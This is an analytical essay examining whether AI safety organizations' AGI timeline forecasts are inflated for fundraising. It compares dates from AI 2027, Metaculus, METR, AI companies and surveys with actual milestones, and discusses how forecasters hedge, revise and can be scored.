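The Atlas Fellowship, a California summer program for talented high school students, stopped in November 2023. It had received $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and FTX's Future Fund. Its organizers said that the funding landscape had changed, that the program had achieved less than they expected, and that some staff thought they would do more good in AI safety careers. The last reason may reflect short timelines, but the first two would have been enough to close many programs.

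Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) closed its funding program for university groups. It handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that supports them, and said its opinion of the groups' value had not changed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, is not accepting applications in fall 2026 for its doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, including a doctoral fellowship on US-China AI governance. Its *Fellowships* page calls this "a pause to reflect" and doesn't mention AI timelines. The page still says that AI safety research may take decades, so it is prudent to start now.

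The most direct evidence comes from an advocate seeking funding for reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to influence children's genes, in the hope of producing people clever enough to make AI safe. The advocate reports that funders have said several times that AGI is coming too soon for the work to matter. This is one person's account, and funders may have had other objections to such a controversial idea. But the advocate has a good reply. If there is a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, a project that needs 20 years has a 10% chance of being ready in time. If the chance of AGI is 40%, the project has a 60% chance, which makes it six times as valuable. "Too soon to matter" is therefore too vague a reason to reject a project that could be very valuable if it worked.

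Some advice has changed more clearly than funding has. The guide for university groups recommends favoring graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two to three years. It also tells organizers who already do good research not to give it up for more organizing. A commenter replied that undergraduates would often be the better choice even over two years, because people with little experience have produced some of the field's best work. Short timelines make it harder to justify programs for people who will need ten years to become useful, but they don't necessarily mean ignoring young people.

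People also disagree about whether short timelines are a reason to avoid doctorates. One forum commenter with short timelines thought fewer people should start them. Another reported that aspiring researchers often choose a doctorate because they think they could have no effect if AGI came soon. Neither comment shows how many people have changed their plans.

The guide also warns that urgency combined with powerlessness is "a recipe for burnout", and suggests that emotional support may become a student group's most important job. The author collected most of the ideas at a three-day workshop for organizers and gives no figures. Long hours and insecure funding can also exhaust people who expect AGI in 2050, so finding out whether short timelines are the cause would require comparing people in similar jobs who expect AGI at different dates.

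The field as a whole has kept growing, and some of its largest funders still support work that takes time. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving was hiring for both its capacity-building team, which helps people enter the field, and a team that plans for short timelines. Claire Zabel, who ran the capacity-building team from 2018 to 2024, had moved to lead the short-timelines team, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*. Greenblatt has short timelines but still thinks the field does too little capacity building, which he blames on funders' mistakes and the work's low status.

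Coefficient Giving says that its other AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines", and that it wants to balance quick action with neglected work that takes a long time. Some of that work still lacks people to do it. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy work in many neglected countries among the gaps, and attributes them mainly to a shortage of promising applications. Coefficient Giving's published totals sort grants by subject, so they don't show how much of the money would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2028.

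Ord suspects that people working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on AGI arriving early, though he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on. One reader of his argument thought almost the opposite, that many people study problems such as the welfare of digital minds or the concentration of power as if they had plenty of time, and that almost none of their reports explain how to solve those problems if AGI comes soon.

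## How the organizations' dates compare with other forecasts and with events

If safety organizations exaggerate to attract money and recruits, their dates should be earlier than those of people who gain nothing from urgency, and AI milestones should keep arriving later than the organizations predicted. Some groups with little to gain do give later dates. But on most of the questions that have been resolved, those groups were less accurate than the safety organizations, because AI improved faster than they expected.

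### Forecasts current in late 2026

Several of the newest forecasts are reactions to a single estimate. In fall 2026 METR judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project considered this estimate the biggest single reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

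Others moved less far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, a change that led to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

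Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has questions about two levels of AI. A "weakly general" system must do several things that an educated person can do, such as solving the math part of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A "general" system must meet harder requirements. In February 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the median forecast for general AI was April 2033. By July, forecasters had moved it 29 months closer, to November 2030, well before METR's estimate.

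AI companies have given some of the nearest dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic also predicted that "powerful AI", which it has compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, would arrive by early 2027.

In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

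| Forecaster and date | What arrives | When | What the forecaster gains from a near date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Grants and gifts |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Grants and gifts |
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | AI that contributes more than people do to research at the leading company | About 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 | Grants |
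| Toby Ord, July 2026 | Transformative AI | Probably a decade away | Attention for his cause |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027, probably by the end of 2028 | Readers |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Listeners |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Attention for its warnings |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 | Little |
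| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 | Little |
| Heads of three AI companies, by April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Investors and customers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Investors and customers |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Mixed: more funding, but a risk of looking foolish |

The rows describe different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Even so, the safety organizations don't stand out as a group. Their dates run from 2027 to the mid-2030s, and the dates from Metaculus and the companies fall inside that range. Only the date from the researchers' survey, which is three years old, is clearly later.

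AI companies have even more to gain from predicting that AGI is near than nonprofits do, since investors will pay more for a company that is about to build it. But such predictions can also lead to regulation. In July, AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government for help in slowing it down. A slowdown could lower the value of the employees' own shares. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought competition between the companies could make a slowdown unlikely, in which case the employees risked little by signing.

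Safety groups have sometimes argued against the companies' dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, worked out what the prediction would have to mean to be testable, and concluded that it was unlikely to come true. A group that wanted the most alarming date could have quoted Anthropic's prediction instead of disputing it.

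### How independent the outsiders are

The agreement would be stronger evidence if the outsiders were more independent. One participant in an online argument about forecasting thought that Metaculus attracts an unusually large share of people who worry about AI risk or work in AI. Sentinel exists to anticipate catastrophes, so its forecasters may have been more inclined than most to believe in this one. METR, whose estimate changed so many minds in November, is also a safety organization, and an error in that estimate would carry over to many of the November forecasts.

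METR also said it would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a doubling of the rate, with 80% of it due to AI, means AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. At 1.2, the forecasters would have had much less reason to bring their dates forward.

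People further from the field often give much later dates. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote about how much the debate over timelines had changed. A reader objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people in tech circles. The reader said that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that the physicists may not know the latest AI, and that the technologists may not know how hard physics is.

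Surveys of AI researchers reach beyond the safety community, but the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 2047. For the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, so the 69-year gap can't be a real difference in when the technology will exist. Critics can cite 2116 to make the safety organizations look extreme, and defenders can cite 2047 to make them look less so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

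Some people with less to gain expect AGI later, as they would if the critics were right. But that may be because they follow AI less closely. Checking whose earlier predictions came true is one way to choose between these explanations.

### Milestones that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks experts, the public and *superforecasters* about AI. Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and few have a career that depends on AI. In October 2026 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the panel's forecasts, his own and several others with what had happened:

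| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
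| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and GDP | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

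Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they predicted something within 6 months, it usually took 6 to 18 months.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a quarter of experts had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at around 81%, and another quarter at 30%. If the chance was the same every year, these figures imply about 10% and 2% a year, so even the more optimistic experts would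 have thought a solution within about a year unlikely. Todd had given a solution by the end of 2027 a 7% chance. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted such rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd has an interest in this result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He also scored many of the forecasts before their deadlines, which favors his conclusion because a forecast can be shown to be too slow before its deadline, but not too fast. His own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may still turn out too high. But the errors in mathematics and programming are too large for early scoring to explain, and the scores are public.

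Todd blames part of his own error on expecting test scores to rise by equal amounts rather than doubling. If a low score keeps doubling in equal periods, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as it later does to rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects equal additions will see the first rise and predict 12% after 10%. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted something halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

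Safety researchers made similar mistakes. Several years ago, Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a well-known pessimist about AI risk, gave it 16%, and superforecasters later gave it about 5%. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard in the summer of 2025. Yudkowsky came closest, but one event is weak evidence about who forecasts better, since it favors 16% over 8% by only two to one.

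In spring 2026, a Redwood Research author reported a similar error. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the author had expected AI to handle tasks about 4 times as long as it could on METR's tests, but the true ratio seemed to be about 20. The year before, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had moved its near-term forecast later, giving AI a lower chance of taking over all AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast.

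These results are only limited evidence against the charge, because the critics object to the dates given for AGI, and hardly anyone raises money by citing FrontierMath scores. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve at mathematics and still predict too early a date for it to do most people's jobs. None of the main AGI dates had arrived by December 2026. By then AI could solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and it was speeding up research at at least one leading company. But no company had yet chosen to do without human researchers, and the effects on the wider economy were small.

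### Predictions that came late

The best-known dated forecast from a safety organization is *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. On the predictions they could measure, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

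Some of the early errors were large. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Respondents to a broader survey made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

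The pace can be turned into dates. The scenario begins in April 2025 and has AI automate all programming at the start of 2027, 21 months later, with superintelligence by the end of that year:

| Actual pace compared with the scenario | Programming automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

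Events ran behind the scenario, as the critics would predict, but the lag would delay superintelligence by one or two years, not decades. The scenario's creators had also expected some delay, since their median forecasts were later than 2027. They graded their own predictions, although they published each one and its result in a spreadsheet.

One critic thought the 65% figure made the scenario look too good, because it came mainly from measures such as test scores and data center construction. Everything later in the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the critic calculated from the group's own figures that this speedup was only 17% of what was predicted. Yet by November, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimate put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew greatly within a few months or one of the estimates is badly wrong.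 The result surprised Lifland and colleagues, who in August had put the chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November at less than 4%, even in their fastest model.

Very public predictions have done worse than the forecasts that Todd scored. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the "loudest" predictions about AI, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. It marked four as wrong:

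- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Five predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and a site that collects attention-getting predictions will include many bold ones. But the list is consistent with the idea that the public is misled by which forecasts get quoted. A person who followed only the most quoted claims would have thought that forecasters' dates were consistently too early, while most of the ordinary forecasts in the panel were too late. Three of the four misses came from people running AI companies, and none came from a safety nonprofit.

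A missed date is poor evidence that someone was trying to raise money, because forecasts of near dates can also be wrong when almost nobody gains from them. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. That month passed, and by July 2026 the median was September 2027. Forecasters who had expected the progress of 2022 and 2023 to come much later may have overreacted to it.

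### When long timelines became short

Toner recalled that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people counted as having short timelines if they thought very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within 30. An 8,500-word post from 2016 argued that there was more than a 10% chance of it by 2036. By 2025, the forecasts people called long were often as short as those that had once seemed bold. Toby Ord's estimate of about a decade, for example, is one of the more cautious forecasts in the table above.

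The safety community predicted early dates before most others did, and many others later moved toward them. AI researchers moved less far, with their median for high-level machine intelligence going from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The early forecasters may have seen real evidence that others came to recognize. They may also have persuaded others, but most of the movement followed the release of new AI systems that anyone could try.

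In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Her median date was about 2050, later than some other forecasts. In 2025 Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong that this estimate was plainly unsound, and that it had guided the field's funding along with an estimate by one of Cotra's colleagues that the risk of disaster was only about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI should expect Open Philanthropy to judge its funding requests on roughly those views. He asked whether anyone who expected AI sooner had been able to direct large grants before ChatGPT.

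Several people replied that they had. According to one, many of the staff had median estimates of less than 30 years, and most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI, because the staff thought they could do more good in that case. Another had worked on a later Open Philanthropy report that pointed to shorter timelines. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but its basic model had existed since December 2021, and further work and reviews had delayed it. These replies didn't publicly document who had decided what, so outsiders still can't tell how much the 2050 figure affected particular grants.

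If Yudkowsky is right, the pressure on organizations before 2022 was the opposite of what the critics describe, and an applicant to the largest funder would have done better to sound less urgent. He also complained that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for criticism of its views, it gave all the prize money to entries that argued for later dates or lower risk. Those entries may have been the best, and Yudkowsky is not neutral, because his institute wanted funding. But another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously and insisted on secrecy, which people who mainly wanted to profit from short timelines would not have done. The two feared that talking openly would draw others into AI without convincing them of the danger.

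Whether the later timeline was a harmful mistake depends partly on the alternatives, and a funder that relied on neutral outsiders would have planned for even slower progress. Cotra expected in her report that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. One defender of Open Philanthropy concluded that nearly everyone outside the field had underestimated AI in the 2020s by more than Open Philanthropy had.

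Cotra's work also helped others reach earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, changed the assumptions in her spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that the method was weak, since people could get either 2030 or 2050 from the same model by choosing assumptions that matched their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. That tendency can leave sincere bias in even a detailed public forecast.

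Cook's spending model suggests that planning for too late a date can be a serious mistake, but nobody yet knows whether the early dates are correct. Yudkowsky has declined to give an official date, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. One person in the dispute thought there was about a 50% chance that AI able to destroy humanity would arrive only after 2037. If it does, Cotra's forecast of 2050 may prove more accurate than the date implied by Yudkowsky's bet.

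## Holding forecasters to hedged and revised dates

Forecasts about test scores or revenue are fairly easy to check once the deadline passes. AGI forecasts are harder because speakers hedge them, leave the event undefined, or change the date before it arrives.

### Words that no outcome can refute

"AGI could arrive by 2030" is true whether AGI arrives in 2028, in 2050 or never. The same problem applies to "plausible", the word 80,000 Hours chose in 2025. Such words may honestly describe a forecaster's uncertainty, but listeners have to guess the probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

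A forecast can give a date and a probability without making clear what event it predicts. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. These could happen years apart. Redwood Research, which had to define Anthropic's "powerful AI" for itself, estimated about a 6% chance that it would arrive by early 2027. It also wished that Anthropic had predicted some earlier steps so that outsiders could check progress.

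Forecasters can also replace a date before anyone can mark it wrong. Some of these revisions follow from arithmetic, though they may look like evasion. The invented forecaster whose median for AGI was the end of 2032 gave it an 8% chance of arriving in 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to the end of 2033. An honest forecaster's date should therefore move slightly later after each year that brings neither AGI nor other relevant news.

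### How experts explain a missed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he asked experts why their predictions had failed, few said their understanding of the world had been wrong. Some said the conditions for the prediction had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said the event had almost happened, or that they had made the right mistake because the opposite error would have been worse.

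Experts also commonly defended failed predictions by saying that only the timing was wrong. An expert who had predicted the breakup of Canada could say that Quebec would still secede one day. No result can refute this claim, because the event could always happen later.

Tetlock had also asked experts beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. Those answers can be used with Bayes's rule to calculate how much each result should have changed their minds. The experts who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than that.

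Tetlock accepted that such defenses are sometimes correct. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 and sees it arrive in 2033 was wrong only about the timing. But an urgency claim is mostly a claim about timing. If a group said 2030 and AGI arrives in 2050, the reason it gave donors to hurry was wrong, even though it was right that AGI was possible.

### The year in the title

*AI 2027* was an attempt to avoid vagueness. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". They said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they wanted to make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right".

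Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI to automate programming and reach superintelligence was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031, although a reader would naturally take the title *AI 2027* to mean that the group expected this in 2027. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", put the other members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The scenario itself mentioned the later medians only in a footnote.

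The year came from Kokotajlo, whose median was 2027 when the group started writing. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was nearly final, and the group decided that rewriting the story would take too long. At that point, he still thought 2027 was the most likely year.

In mid-2025 someone asked online whether the group had believed its timeline or had chosen a near date to scare people. Kokotajlo answered, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." He added that he now put the 50% point at the end of 2028, about a year later than before.

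His earlier statements support him. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists his past forecasts, in which his median had been 2027 since December 2022, more than two years before the scenario came out. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at about 50%. Someone who privately expected AGI much later would have had little reason to plan his finances around 2027.

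Lifland's account supports the critics slightly more. He said he had thought 2027 plausible enough, and that the date's potential to spread was not an explicit consideration. But he recalled giving some weight to the argument that people needed to hear that things could get crazy very soon. He thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his and Kokotajlo's. A wish to warn people therefore made at least one member of the group more comfortable with keeping 2027, though the group did not invent the date to frighten them.

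### The dates move out and back in

The AI Futures Project has published its members' medians for AGI, by which it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Some reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | A new model of AI progress |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to that model |
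| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A second, rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave this level of AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, without giving a single median for the group. Ten months earlier, Lifland's own median had been 2035.

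Newspapers noticed the later dates first. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Like several other outlets, it compared the scenario's most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two and a half years, but comparing a mode of 2027 with a median of December 2030 makes the delay look like about three and a half. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said that the group was "backpedaling" and wrongly called 2027 its "central estimate" when the scenario came out.

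The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. In the comments on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a member said they had written to each publication and that the only one to reply denied any error. Forecasters have a reason not to publish later dates if the press treats every one as a retreat.

The 2026 revisions moved the dates earlier instead. In April, the AI Futures Project wrote "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The November change was much larger and depended mostly on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic.

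According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speedup ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. METR concluded that growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the change. The public version of the report omits the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders can't check it. Jessica Taylor's 2019 complaint about secret reasons for short timelines applies here, although METR was an outside evaluator, unlike the organization in her essay.

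Critics answered within two weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely confirmed METR's findings but then decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. METR had ruled out computing power for training as the cause, but Tadepalli thought computing power for experiments was a likely one. Tadepalli also pointed out that the report was about automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts at everything, and the report contains no evidence about that step.

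### Honest updating or a claim that cannot fail?

Critics argue that a forecast with enough adjustable parts can be made to fit any outcome. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the length of task that an Automated Coder would have to manage from three years of human work to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", Anthropic's newest model at the time. This may have been good judgment, but nobody else could have derived the number. Someone experimenting with the group's model found that changing one disputed setting, so that each doubling in task length took as much progress as the last, pushed the predicted date for the Automated Coder back to 2042.

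The group's practical message also stays the same whatever the date, and would be the same with a median forecast of 2028 or 2045. In January 2026 the group said it had believed, both in April 2025 and since, that superintelligence "might be built soon" and that people should therefore prepare.

Defenders can point out that Lifland's published median moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, while the group was raising money. A group that changed its forecasts to suit its fundraising would have moved the date earlier or kept quiet. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario, they led with a pace of 65% rather than the 75% that averaging the individual predictions would have given, because they thought the lower figure was the better measure.

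The group also named some of its evidence in advance. In the comments on the April update, a member of the AI Futures Project said that a solid trend in "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the people who use it, would be especially useful for forecasting. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that the old method, which relied on task length, had "huge weaknesses", and it made uplift in coding the preferred method. METR provided this kind of evidence in November, when it estimated how far AI had sped up Anthropic's progress.

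Another test is whether anyone could have predicted the direction of the revisions. An honest forecaster who expects to shorten a timeline next year should shorten it now. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Five moves in the same direction suggest that he was changing his mind too slowly and that his earlier dates were too late, judged by his later forecasts, which is the opposite of what the critics allege.

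Social influence is a less flattering explanation for part of that run. Lifland wrote that in 2021 he had discounted short timelines because people in AI safety were "biased toward / selected for" them. He could not fully remember why he moved his forecast to 2035 when he revised it in 2024, but thought that spending time with people who had shorter timelines was part of the reason. His colleagues may have had good arguments, or he may simply have absorbed their views, which is how sincere bias would spread.

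Honest forecasts can also move too much. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028. If the forecaster uses evidence correctly, the squares of all later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 by the time the answer is known. A fall to 8% followed by a jump to 50% already adds up to 0.12² + 0.42², or about 0.19, with the largest change still to come. One such case proves little because the rule holds only on average, but a forecaster whose totals were higher than expected on average across many questions would be overreacting to news.

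Together, the revisions look much more like honest updating than like an attempt to keep a claim from being proved wrong. The group made them publicly and gave reasons, and some went against its interests. But honest dates can still be unreliable, and METR's estimate surprised the group. Donors who see a median move by several years in one year should treat the next median as a rough guide. The November forecast can at least be proved wrong soon, because it predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

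### The swings of 2025

Many other people changed their forecasts and then changed them back. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a review of the year for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) writes that short timelines spread in early 2025 after OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had trained them on math and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work. It mostly didn't, and the models still couldn't reliably do tasks such as booking a flight.

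Wiblin gave two further reasons why forecasts moved later again. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to have come from letting models think for longer, and there weren't enough chips in the world to increase thinking time another hundredfold. Training by trial and error also used computing power very inefficiently, since a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Over the year, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

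Wiblin recorded this on January 29, 2026, and warned that he wasn't very confident in the explanation, because AI companies had always found something new to scale up. He said in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the review might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Programmers had discovered in December that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete large projects on its own, although he had seen no progress on the obstacles people had worried about. He also now thought longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed. By then the Metaculus median was back to November 2030.

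The July episode includes a reason to distrust both swings in forecasters' dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests of AI, began to rise two to three times faster in September 2024 and kept up that pace. Forecasters moved their dates more than two years later and then three years earlier while this index, the main measure of progress, stayed roughly on trend. Some of them had learned things that the index doesn't capture, but a forecaster who had watched only the index would have had less to retract.

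80,000 Hours had decided in March 2025 to base its strategy on AGI, so it did not stand to gain by explaining at length why AGI might take longer. But the review also contained a section called "Even long timelines are short". That may well be true, since 2033 is not far off for a society that has to prepare for AGI. It also means that a two-year delay did not change the call to action, and a listener would want to know how long a delay would have to be to change it.

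### Probabilities, scores and bets

A checkable forecast gives an event, a date, a probability and a way to decide whether the event has happened. The simplest way to score it is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and it doesn't arrive by then, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

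| Stated chance of AGI by 2030 | Score if it does not arrive | Score if it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The score rewards people for saying what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% and says so can expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the same person said 80% to sound more urgent, they could expect a worse score of 0.46. The table also shows how vague words can hide large differences between forecasts. No attack came after the analysts of 1951 wrote of a "serious possibility", so those who meant 20% would have scored 0.04 and those who meant 80% would have scored 0.64.

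A score of 0.09 is good, but it doesn't show that 30% was the right number. Someone who said 5% would have done better on this question, perhaps by luck. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 30% chance each and none of them happens, that is evidence of exaggeration, because it would happen only about 3% of the time if the 30% forecasts were right. AGI arrives at most once, and forecasts for 2028, 2029 and 2030 are closely related, so they don't count as ten separate tests.

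Scoring predictions about earlier steps helps only partly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. But it notes that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still have long timelines if they think the tests are a poor guide to AGI.

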